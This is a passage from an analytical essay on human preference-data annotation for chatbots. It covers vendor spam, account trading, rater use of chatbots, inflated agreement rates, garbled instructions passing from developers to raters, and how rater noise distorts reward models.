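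According to the documents, contributors flooded the project with spam, which Scale described as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The contributors were independent contractors who worked through Scale's platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. A former Remotasks manager who had reviewed and approved their work said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said there weren't enough staff to track down the spammers, and remembered that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the project. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some of those Scale caught used a VPN to hide their location and came back.

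Scale tried to stop the spammers. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. In memos and guidelines, it also told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would have excluded careful contributors in those countries along with the spammers, and anyone with a VPN could get around it.

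Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

His reply and the contractors' accounts could both be true, because a vendor can pay for spam and then delete it. If Scale did this, it bore the loss. In the $6 example, it would have paid $4 to the spammer and another $4 to whoever replaced the work. A former contributor quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) said that Scale "had no authentication at the beginning", which is surprising if Scale was bearing the loss, since checking people carefully before letting them in could have reduced it. Perhaps Scale needed contributors so urgently that it accepted the loss, or perhaps some of the spam got through and Google paid for it.

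The published evidence shows that Scale knew about the spam, had a definition of it and ordered countermeasures, but not how much spam there was, what share the safeguards removed, or what Google received. The figure of 800 spammers is one person's recollection. In the passage that ArnoldIT quotes, Inc. says only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data. Google kept working with Scale for more than a year afterwards and left only when Meta bought its stake in Scale. Google might have stayed because the filters worked, or because it didn't notice that they had failed.

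Osborne's reply also covers only spam. A spam filter will probably let through a fluent but mistaken paragraph about tax by a contributor without a law degree. Filters have even less to check when the contributor only chooses between two answers.

### False identities and machine-written answers

Even a vendor that checks identities may not know who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Outlier pays contributors different rates depending on their country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth much more than one registered in India. People in lower-wage countries buy or rent the higher-paying accounts and connect through a residential proxy, which makes their traffic appear to come from a home in the right country.

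The reporters tested this trade in several ways. One reporter, using a false name and a Spanish phone number, let a man with a Kenyan number start opening an Outlier account. Outlier sent a text message and asked for a photo of an identity document, and the reporters stopped there. They then paid a seller $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour, and another $30 for an extra he said they needed. He asked for $50 more and never delivered the account. They also advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings, and six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said a Canadian account owner already gave him 50%. Another, who managed a team, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

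These tests show that many people want to trade accounts, but not how many false accounts do paid work. The reporters never completed a task through one, and the seller who took their $100 may have had nothing to sell. Another dealer's claim that he obtained ten accounts a day is also unverified.

Renting an account changes the worker's incentives. A worker who receives 40% of a $35 hourly rate loses only $14 if the platform refuses to pay for an hour, but can also lose access to the account. The man with the Canadian account said platforms suspended people for poor work, and that good work had kept him safe. If he is right, quality checks catch only the impostors who do poor work. That matters little to a developer who wants correct answers in mathematics, but one who wants to know which answer people in Spain prefer may instead be learning what someone in Nairobi thinks they prefer.

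Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it monitors behavior and investigates suspicious accounts. It did not answer directly when asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany said it had begun to ban many more people, so the firm may have become stricter.

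Raters may also have a chatbot do the judging. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs to look for people who had used a language model for at least one written answer. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

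Every participant had an approval rate above 98%, meaning that earlier customers had accepted nearly all of their work. On Mechanical Turk, these high rates did almost nothing to screen out people who used chatbots. The approval rates a vendor advertises for its raters may therefore show how often customers accept work without knowing who or what produced it.

Other estimates that Xu and Malkin collect fall between these extremes. In one online survey, 34% of participants admitted to using a language model. Another study estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one when summarizing texts, and researchers in a third suspected about 21% of focus group participants of using one. The studies used different methods, and none measured language model use among people comparing chatbot answers for a vendor.

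Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and their count included people who only polished their grammar. Each of their groups had only about 50 people. Their best clue, pasted text, would be less useful with preference data, because a rater who asks a chatbot to choose copies the question and answers out but needs only one click to enter the result. Software that tracks the rater's screen might record the copying, but the vendor would usually hold those records.

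Blocking chatbots doesn't necessarily improve the work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the data got worse. On Prolific, they asked a group of 50 people not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it. They suspected at most four people in the comparison group, so the difference could easily be chance. They found no one using an AI agent that fills in web pages by itself. When they tried such agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but a vendor can't rely on newer agents doing the same.

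### Selling credentials and checking them

Vendors charge more for experts, so removing a fake one costs them more. Suppose a developer pays $100 an hour for people with doctorates and the vendor pays them $65. After eight weeks, the vendor discovers that 20 of its 200 experts have no doctorate. If each works 30 hours a week, removing them costs the vendor $21,000 a week in margin until it finds replacements. The developer has also already paid $480,000 for their work and may want a refund.

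Admitting a problem with raters' diplomas costs a vendor more every week, while checking a diploma costs the same on any day. A vendor that cared only about money would therefore check diplomas at the start or not at all. But early checks slow recruitment, and fast recruitment is a large part of what developers pay for.

The same vendor also has a strong reason to police credentials. If developers stopped trusting them, it could lose the $189,000 a week it earns from the 180 genuine experts. It should therefore want to remove anyone a developer or journalist could easily expose. That includes someone who submits gibberish, but may not include a fluent writer with an invented degree.

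In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli says leaked documents show that Scale sold programs as the work of experts while hiring in bulk without proper vetting. He also cites an investigation by the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of people with strong credentials had been recruited as "AI tutors" and then left idle.

Even a verified expert may be working outside their field. In the article that Casilli reprints, one GlobalLogic super rater had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy, though he said he had "no knowledge" of these subjects. A writer at the same firm had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. A developer that knows only that a "super rater" judged a comparison can't tell whether the rater understood it.

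### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Developers who can't check raters' expertise may ask how often the raters agree, but a vendor can easily raise that figure without improving the work. If two raters each choose the right answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of comparisons and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Now suppose the vendor makes them meet to settle the other 32%, as GlobalLogic's raters did. Afterwards they agree on everything. If the right rater wins the argument with probability $w$, the share of correct final answers is

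$$0.64 + 0.32\,w$$

If the more domineering rater wins whether right or wrong, $w$ is one half. The agreement rate then rises from 68% to 100%, but accuracy is still 80%, the same as a single rater's.

Meetings can do better than that if one rater has looked up the airline's rules and can show them to the other, which would push $w$ towards 1 and accuracy towards 96%. The Guardian reported that such meetings can improve accuracy, but Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the result. The GlobalLogic worker who described the meetings thought that popularity could matter more than objectivity. This is only her account, and nobody has published the ratings from before and after the meetings.

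If a third rater broke the tie without knowing what the others chose, accuracy would be 89.6%. A meeting would match that only if the rater who was right won four arguments in five. A third judgment costs the vendor $4 in the example and leaves the original disagreement in the records. A meeting may well be cheaper, and it lets the vendor report complete agreement.

A vendor is most tempted to inflate agreement between raters when its contract sets a target for it. To reach 90% agreement by careful work alone, two raters would each have to be right about 95% of the time. The vendor could also reach it by settling 22 of every 32 disputes in a meeting, which would not improve accuracy if the louder rater wins. Or it could drop the disputed comparisons. The raters would then agree on all the remaining comparisons and be right on 94% of them, but the developer would lose the ones that people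 find hardest. Raters may also converge without a meeting, because someone who expects to lose the argument can save time by guessing what the other rater will choose.

### Rejected work and unpaid raters

Contributors often complain that good work was rejected without pay, though outsiders can rarely judge the work. Inc.'s *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024) describes one of the most detailed complaints, about a Remotasks project called Bulba Ice. The project offered small-business owners up to $700 for each set of data about their business, if the client accepted it. Contributors didn't know who the client was. Despite the similar name, the project didn't involve rating answers.

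Dawn Alderson submitted five datasets to Remotasks, which accepted three and paid her $2,100. She then spent a weekend preparing 37 more. The project stopped without warning in March 2024, and weeks later she learned that Remotasks had rejected all 37 because they repeated certain questions. She says a manager had told her this was allowed, and believes the company owes her about $25,000. Another contributor received $5,600 four months late, after saying he would call a lawyer.

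Scale replied that it had received more submissions than expected, had taken longer than planned to review them, and had paid in full for all eligible datasets. Rejecting Alderson's data might have been fair, since a client has less use for 37 similar datasets than for 37 different ones. But these were also circumstances in which a vendor gains from rejecting good work. The project had ended, and payment depended on a client whose decision the contributors couldn't see. One manager was responsible for more than a thousand contributors and thousands of datasets, so rejecting a dataset probably took much less work than reviewing it. Scale told contributors that it would delete the rejected data. They had no way to check, though nothing in the reporting shows that Scale or its client used it.

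Other complaints come from people who did rate answers. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted more than 200 data workers and interviewed over 50. An Outlier worker in India had compared pairs of AI answers for about three days and earned $20 to $30 when the firm suspended his account for an unspecified breach of its policy. He said he never received the money. A teacher in the United States spent two hours rewriting a document, and the system flagged two problems. She fixed one but couldn't find the other before time ran out, so she faced getting no pay for the task. Outlier replied to the reporters but didn't answer their specific questions.

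Several complaints have led to lawsuits. One, filed in December 2024, alleges that Scale promised a contractor $25 an hour and paid him only part of it. A source at Scale told the Guardian (*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*) that rates change after recruitment only if workers choose to join lower-paid projects. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers in such cases, says its clients could not appeal decisions by the automated system that controlled their pay. This is the plaintiffs' account, but if raters really can't appeal, the vendor loses very little when it rejects work by mistake.

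A supervisor can also demand something from the agent by threatening to reject their work, which economists call extortion. In Tirole's workshop, the engineer could hide faults but not invent them. Suppose a reviewer can do both. A rater loses $4 for each comparison the reviewer marks as bad, and the reviewer asks for $3 to mark it as good. If only careless raters have to pay, a careful one keeps $4 and a careless one keeps $1, so careful reading is still worth $3. If the reviewer can also threaten careful raters with a false bad report, everyone pays and keeps $1, and careful reading earns nothing extra. Extortion therefore weakens incentives even more than a bribe to hide real faults.

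A reviewer's threat to falsely report a careful rater works only if the reviewer gains by carrying it out. The usual remedy for bribery creates that gain. It pays the reviewer a bounty for each report of bad work, equal to the $4 the rater loses, so the reviewer also earns $4 for each false report. A vendor that keeps the pay for rejected work gains without a bounty, because it saves $4 with each rejection.

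None of the complaints describes anyone demanding money to withdraw a bad report, so extortion in this strict sense remains a theoretical possibility for annotation. A vendor could get much the same result from raters who accept unpaid training or redo work without pay because they fear losing their accounts. Participants in Bulba Ice say at least 50 accounts were deactivated after people complained about late payment.

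How much a vendor can gain this way depends on how easily it can replace raters. In 2024 one Remotasks chat channel had 461,000 members, so an unpaid rater who left would have been easy to replace. A dermatologist who charges $250 an hour is harder to replace, so one would expect vendors to treat specialists better. The vendor also needs raters to believe that it pays for good work, because they have no financial reason to be careful if careful work is as likely to go unpaid as careless work.

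### The experiment with pollution auditors

No one has run an experiment on how vendors report bad work, but there is a very good one on a similar problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required these factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could win more business.

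The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

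To check the auditors' honesty under the old system, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had kept it. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

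The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Factories under the new rules, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution, but the share that met the legal limits hardly changed. Some auditors still understated pollution. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings for smoke particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

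Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues also point out that a fixed fee and an assigned auditor protect the factory. An auditor who negotiates a price could demand as much as the factory would pay to avoid a bad report.

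In the annotation market, the vendor resembles the factory, the developer resembles the regulator, and the closest equivalent of the auditor is a reviewer the vendor employs to check its own output. A reviewer who rejects too many comparisons may be unwelcome on the next project, much as a strict auditor was in Gujarat. The experiment makes it much more plausible that the same reviewers would report more faults if someone other than the vendor chose them, paid them and repeated some of their checks.

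The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to annotation. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument and get nearly the same number. Experts agree much less often about which of two answers is better, so pay tied to repeated checks would reward luck more often than it did in Gujarat. The effect also depends on penalties. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity, and did so to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. Factories therefore had a reason to pollute less once the reports became honest. A developer can refuse a batch or change vendors, but it has to be willing to do so.

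A developer can look for signs of skipped work without running an audit by comparing a vendor's price with the cost of doing the work properly. Under the old system in Gujarat, factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements. Similarly, if careful rating costs $4 per comparison and each review costs $2, a vendor that promises three reviews of every comparison has to spend $10 on it. If it charges $6, it is either losing money or not doing all of the reviews.

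## How instructions change between developer and rater

A careful rater can still pick the answer the developer would have rejected, because the rater may be applying a different rule from the one the developer had in mind. Vendors return raters' judgments to developers and also pass the developer's idea of a good answer to the raters. That idea goes through several people, each of whom rephrases it for the next. The table shows how an invented instruction for the power bank question changes along the way.

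| Who | Rule they work with | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prefer the answer that leaves the user better off. A harmful falsehood outweighs tone and detail. | |
| Vendor's project manager | Look for errors, then compare completeness, then tone. | Adds an order of steps, but loses the difference between a harmful error and a trivial one |
| Reviewer | Send back choices that ignore completeness. | Drops most fact-checking, because missing detail is quicker to spot |
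| Rater | Unless a mistake is obvious, pick the fuller answer. | Keeps only what the reviewer reacts to |

Answer B is longer and wrongly allows the power bank in the hold, a mistake few people would notice at a glance. The rater picks B and the reviewer approves it, although everyone involved was only trying to make the rule easier to use.

### What the developer writes down

The developer simplifies its idea before the vendor sees it. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, quotes an engineer at a German computer vision company who turned business requirements into requirements for labels. He defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". By that definition, a rater who works around a flaw in the guidelines is producing noise.

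Developers rarely publish their guides for chatbot raters, but some became public by accident. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarizes the 85 documents. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google's projects. They described weaknesses of Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. Meta's files set standards for how expressive a speaking chatbot should be and included labeled audio clips. Project Xylophone, one of at least ten xAI projects, had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics.

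At least in Bard's case, the raters worked from both a list of faults to correct and a general description of a good answer. The list is easier to follow than the description, but it goes out of date quickly because the next version of the model may not have the same faults. Anyone with the link could edit some of the files, so a stranger could have rewritten a rule, though Ticong reports no case of this.

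Longer guides don't remove the need for judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a rater has to interpret the user's question, decide which principles apply to it, and settle any conflict between them. "Avoid harm" and "respect free speech" are both reasonable principles, but a rater can't tell from them which should take priority in a borderline case.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes two measures of how raters use this freedom. The first counts how often a rater goes against a choice that all the principles support, which the paper calls arbitrary discretion. The second, principle supremacy, covers cases where the principles conflict. For a rater $a$ and two principles $c$ and $c'$, it is

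$$PS_{c>c'}(a) = \frac{\text{conflicts in which } a \text{ sides with } c}{\text{all conflicts between } c \text{ and } c'}$$

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers in which one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier, and chooses the more accurate one in 60 of them. The supremacy of accuracy over friendliness is then 0.6 for this rater. It should be 1 if the developer meant accuracy always to win. The lower figure shows that the priority was lost, but not whether the developer, the vendor or the rater was responsible.

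### What the vendor adds

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation firms in mid-2019. One employed about 200 salaried data workers in Buenos Aires. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, almost all of them refugees from the Middle East. The 24 interviews also included managers at three larger vendors and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin. The projects described in detail all involved images, so the study is better evidence of how vendors handle instructions than of how raters judge text.

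People at both firms and at the larger vendors described quality to the researchers in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. In one project, a Spanish client sent step-by-step instructions, with example pictures, for outlining damage in photographs of cars. The Sofia firm's founder, Eva, explained the instructions in English. Ali, who managed the project, translated for colleagues whose Arabic was better than their English, watched them practice, and answered their questions online. If their outlines differed too much, he called them in for an "alignment meeting".

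The vendor added a translation, a demonstration and someone to ask, but the purpose of the work was not passed on. Eva believed the pictures were for an app that would process insurance claims, while Ali did not know what they were for and did not ask. He focused on outlining each damaged area precisely. An insurer might care more about whether a dent is severe enough to require a new door, but Ali had no way of knowing that.

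Vendors also invent rules when the client provides none. A large local company had several vendors, including the Buenos Aires firm, compete for a contract by classifying vehicles at a gas station, and let them choose the categories. The firm's team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether an SUV was a car. Nati, the team's quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". To save time, each person counted only one category, so there was no second count to check for errors. Nati said the client would not pay for cross-checking.

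The same habit would do more damage in preference data. When people count vehicles for a client, it's fine for them to use the client's definition of a truck. But if a developer wants to learn which answer people prefer, and raters choose the answer they think the developer prefers, the developer learns only what raters think it prefers.

A vendor can also improve a rule. According to *The Data-Production Dispositif*, which draws partly on the same fieldwork, the Buenos Aires firm's project managers and team leaders wrote instructions together with its largest client, an e-commerce company. The client had bought data work from the firm for four years and spent considerable time and money training its workers. Writing together combined the client's knowledge of what it needed with the managers' knowledge of which sentences would confuse people. A client that buys a single batch has much less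 reason to make that effort.

More tiers make this cooperation harder. Miceli and colleagues report that some vendors, when short of staff, pass parts of large projects to other firms. If four people in turn pass on a guide with 40 rules, each garbling one rule in twenty, and nobody corrects the mistakes, about 33 rules reach the raters intact, since 0.95 to the fourth power is about 0.81.

### How reviewers and raters shorten the rule

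Reviewers learn the rule partly from corrections. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, remembered thinking the client's instructions on an earlier project were clear and being entirely sure of her interpretation until the client told the team, "No, that's all wrong!" She concluded that she had been wrong all along. If the client doesn't check, a reviewer can go on approving work based on a mistaken interpretation for months and teach it to every rater.

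Raters on platforms get less help. *The Data-Production Dispositif* includes interviews with 33 workers on three platforms in Venezuela, most of whom knew little English. Two of the platforms provided instructions only in English, and the third used machine translations that contained errors. So workers wrote their own guides in Spanish and shared them in private groups. They translated the categories, added examples, and explained how to keep a high accuracy score. One guide to labeling hate speech opened with a promise of the most important tips for avoiding a ban.

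A guide by an experienced colleague is probably more useful than a faulty translation. But its author wants to help readers pass the platform's checks, which is not quite the same as helping them apply the client's rule. If several hundred people follow the same guide, they will also repeat its mistakes.

Gonzalo, a worker on one of these platforms, described how raters learn to predict the checker's judgments. The instructions for a hate speech task gave simple examples, but the posts he had to judge rarely were. If he interpreted the context differently from the client, the client marked his work as wrong. For example, he said that he, as a Latino, would read a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but the client would not. Someone in his position can keep the job by giving the client's reading instead of his own.

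The wording of a task can push raters the same way. One client told its raters, "We value your individual opinion", and then warned that those who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. A rater who doesn't know which opinions count as low quality is safest choosing what most other raters would choose.

Raters also shorten rules because long ones are hard to use. Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers who struggled to write guidelines that were both complete and readable. These researchers thought many errors were honest mistakes caused by tiredness or by shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords. Even a rater who has read the whole guide can't consult it for every comparison, especially with an hourly target. The rater will remember a few rules, most likely the ones that reviewers enforce.

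### Why few questions reach the developer

A rater who finds a rule ambiguous could ask what it means. Elisabeth described the route such a question took in Buenos Aires. The annotator asked her, she asked the team leader, the leader asked the quality department, and the quality department asked its contact at the client, who presumably had superiors to ask as well. Meanwhile, the rater has to guess or wait, and if the vendor pays by the task, waiting may cost an hour's income.

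In practice, workers' questions and concerns rarely reached clients. Managers at the Buenos Aires firm filtered them, and the platforms in Venezuela gave workers no way to send clients feedback. The Buenos Aires firm did send its clients monthly reports that mentioned problems, but Nati said some clients insisted on receiving the reports and never looked at them.

Confidentiality limits how fully even the vendor's own staff can answer raters' questions. The Buenos Aires firm once asked its workers to photograph their own identity documents so that a model could learn to detect fakes. The workers were uneasy and asked what the pictures were for. A manager had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's idea, because the firm had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Mercor's ban on discussing the client's identity makes it harder for raters to work out a project's purpose together.

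Developers have good reasons for secrecy. A rival that read the exposed Google manuals would have learned where Bard was weak and what Google was doing about it. The client in the car damage project considered its labels a strategic advantage and would not let the researchers publish them. But raters often need to know a product's purpose to fill the gaps in a rule. Extra packing tips may help people using a travel assistant but annoy people using a device that reads its answers aloud. A rater who doesn't know which product the answers are for can't tell whether the tips make an answer better.

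Changing rules and short projects add to the difficulty. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* quotes a passage in which a GlobalLogic rater said that raters usually received as little information as possible, or that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. GlobalLogic declined to comment, according to the report that Casilli reprints. A short project may end before a rater learns how the client interprets a rule, as happened to Dawn Alderson on Scale AI's Bulba Ice project.

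Some vendors give raters places to ask questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a public collection of preference data, gathered through Scale AI and another vendor, Translated. It describes Scale's round-the-clock support teams, discussion channels with trained moderators, and a hotline for anonymous concerns. Scale's own support team reviews what workers submit. This support should work well for problems with pay or software. But if a rater asks whether a small factual error outweighs a pleasant tone, a moderator can only repeat the guide or guess, unless someone passes the question on to the developer.

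Raters can also report a problem by skipping an item. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported, based on internal guidance it had seen, that Google had largely stopped GlobalLogic's raters from doing this. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters used to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics, but the new rule said they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

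Google answered that raters also judge style and format. Its spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters judge only what they understand. That is reasonable if raters score each quality separately, because a person who knows nothing about cardiology can still say whether a table is easy to read. But a choice between two answers combines all these qualities in one judgment. If such a rater picks the medical answer with the clearer table, the record looks the same as if a doctor had chosen it, and only the rater's note shows that nobody checked the medicine. How much harm the rule does therefore depends largely on whether Google reads the notes.

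Meta's SAM 3 project, which trained a model to find every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, let annotators reject a phrase as ambiguous. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SAM 3* that "mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and that people may disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. For the test items, the team collected labels from three experts and scored the model in a way that allowed several valid interpretations. A developer buying preference data could similarly let raters mark a comparison as unclear, and keep each rater's judgment. It would still have to find out what was unclear, which is harder with two long answers than with a one-word label for a picture.

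### Whose mistake it was

A project on faces at the Sofia firm shows that similar errors can have different causes. The client's email defined a baby as 0 to 2 years old, a boy or girl as 2 to 16, a man or woman as 16 to 65, and an old man or woman as 65 and over. A girl of exactly two is therefore both a baby and a girl. The client wrote the overlapping rules, so the vendor and annotators could not have resolved the conflict by being more careful.

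When the researchers asked Ali about the categories, he recalled the age range for a woman as 15 to 65, although he had the email to hand. If he briefed his team that way, the vendor changed the rule, and every annotator who followed his briefing would have labeled a 15-year-old girl a woman. This may have been a slip in an interview held in a language he spoke with some difficulty, and nothing suggests that it affected the labels. If Ali had instead passed on the correct age, but one annotator had assumed that women are at least 18, as adults are in many countries, only that annotator would have misread the rule.

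To fix the first mistake, the client has to rewrite the email. To fix the second, the vendor has to correct its briefing, and to fix the third, someone has to talk to one annotator. Nobody asked Ali any questions about the project, so he concluded that it was easy.

Badly written rules for rating chatbots can have worse consequences. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that a Google training document asked contractors to judge whether Bard gave correct doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. If Google's waiver of rigorous fact checks covered such an answer, a rater who followed the guidelines could approve a wrong dose after a quick search.

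Meta had a document of more than 200 pages that defined what its staff and contractors should accept from its chatbots. The rules let chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children and offer false medical information, according to Reuters reporting cited in *15th August 2025* (Willison, 2025). A vendor that passed on such rules perfectly would have delivered consistent but harmful judgments. A rater who ignored them would have done better work, but a reviewer would probably have marked it wrong.

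A developer can sometimes find the cause of an unwanted choice by sending the same comparisons to two vendors. If raters at both vendors make that choice, the developer's own text is the most likely cause. If raters at one vendor agree with each other but differ from those at the other, the vendor's guide or briefing may have changed the rule. If one rater differs from everyone else at the same vendor, that person may have misread the instructions. Miceli and colleagues found that large companies sometimes give several vendors the same data and compare the results. The comparison isn't conclusive, because two vendors may have recruited people with different tastes, and an unusual choice may be a sincere preference.

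Without such a comparison, the rater is likely to get the blame. Scale AI's exposed spreadsheets labeled contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to Ticong, and other files listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". A rater who carefully applied a garbled rule could easily be labeled "low quality".

### When everyone should follow the same rule

Eva reasonably thought that most problems with labels came from different interpretations, not laziness. If half the raters believe that a false statement outweighs a friendly tone and the other half believe the reverse, their choices cancel out and the developer learns neither rule. Strict instructions also protect raters from a reviewer's personal taste, because raters can point to the text. The Buenos Aires firm recorded each change a client requested so that it could prove it had worked as instructed. Its annotators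 seemed to like clear rules too, and felt overwhelmed when the gas station client gave them none.

One of the Venezuelan platforms taught its workers to "think like a machine and not like a human". A worker explained that if she labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might learn to treat it as one. That is good advice for this kind of labeling, but when workers rate preferences, their human reactions may be exactly what the developer is paying for.

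Suppose two answers are both correct, and 70% of careful readers prefer the friendly one while 30% prefer the brisk one. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If the vendor adds a rule that the friendlier answer wins, agreement rises from 58% to 100%. The developer no longer learns that almost a third of readers preferred a different answer, and can't tell this comparison from one where nearly everyone would have picked the same answer. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

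*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI, whose team selected raters partly by agreement, and one from Anthropic, whose team did not. Anthropic's researchers banned only a small number of people who provided very poor data. They said they hoped that varied judgments and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

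How strict the instructions should be depends on whether the developer already knows the answer it wants. It knows a chatbot shouldn't give false advice about batteries on planes, so it can make that rule absolute. Google's DeepMind did something like this when it asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. The developer can let raters choose freely between two accurate answers that differ in length or tone. Many comparisons involve both kinds of question, so the guide has to specify where the strict rule ends.

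A vendor has reason to add fixed rules to the developer's instructions. A fixed rule is quicker to teach and check than judgment, and it raises the agreement rate that the vendor reports. When a project manager adds "if in doubt, choose the friendlier answer" to the guide, the vendor saves money, and the developer sees more consistent data without knowing why.

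## What the distortions do to preference data

Hurried reading, rules of thumb and settled arguments all give the developer the same kind of record: a question, two answers and a letter marking the preferred answer. What a reward model learns from thousands of these records depends largely on whether the raters' mistakes cancel out.

### When careless raters guess

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A, so $p$ is 0.8. A vendor's raters judge 70% of their items with full care and flip a coin on the rest, so their annotation quality η is 0.7. In the rater model of *How Humans Help LLMs*, the share of records in favor of A is then

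$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which comes to 0.71. Answer A stays ahead, and it would stay ahead at any η above zero. The reward model learns a weaker preference in the right direction. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, and a 71% preference to a gap of 0.90.

A developer can make up for much of this by buying more data. For close comparisons, it needs about twice as many records (1/0.7² is 2.04) to be equally sure which answer raters prefer. If raters who read twice as fast cost half as much per comparison, and the vendor passes the saving on, the developer loses almost nothing. If the vendor still charges $6 per comparison, the developer pays about twice as much for the same information.

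Coin flips shrink the score gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. If 99% of careful raters reject an answer that gives a dangerous dose, the true gap is 4.6, more than three times the gap for an 80% preference. With η at 0.7, the reward model learns a gap of 1.7, less than twice the gap it learns for the 80% preference. It still scores the dangerous answer lower, but by too little.

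Guessing can even reverse the order of two answers if raters guess more on some items than on others. A short time limit should cause the most guessing where raters have facts to look up. Suppose η is 0.9 when two answers differ only in tone and 0.4 when they differ only in accuracy, and 80% of careful raters prefer the friendlier answer in the first case and the more accurate one in the second. The reward model learns a gap of 1.21 for friendliness and 0.49 for accuracy. If the gaps add up, careful raters would be evenly split between an accurate, blunt answer and a friendly, inaccurate one, but the model predicts that only 33% of raters would prefer the accurate answer.

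*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the usual reference for how noise in preference data affects a finished chatbot, though the experiment is fairly old. The researchers trained a language model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to summarize Reddit posts and continue dialogues. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained the small model on the result. They then used the reward model to count how often the small model's answers beat those it had given before this training.

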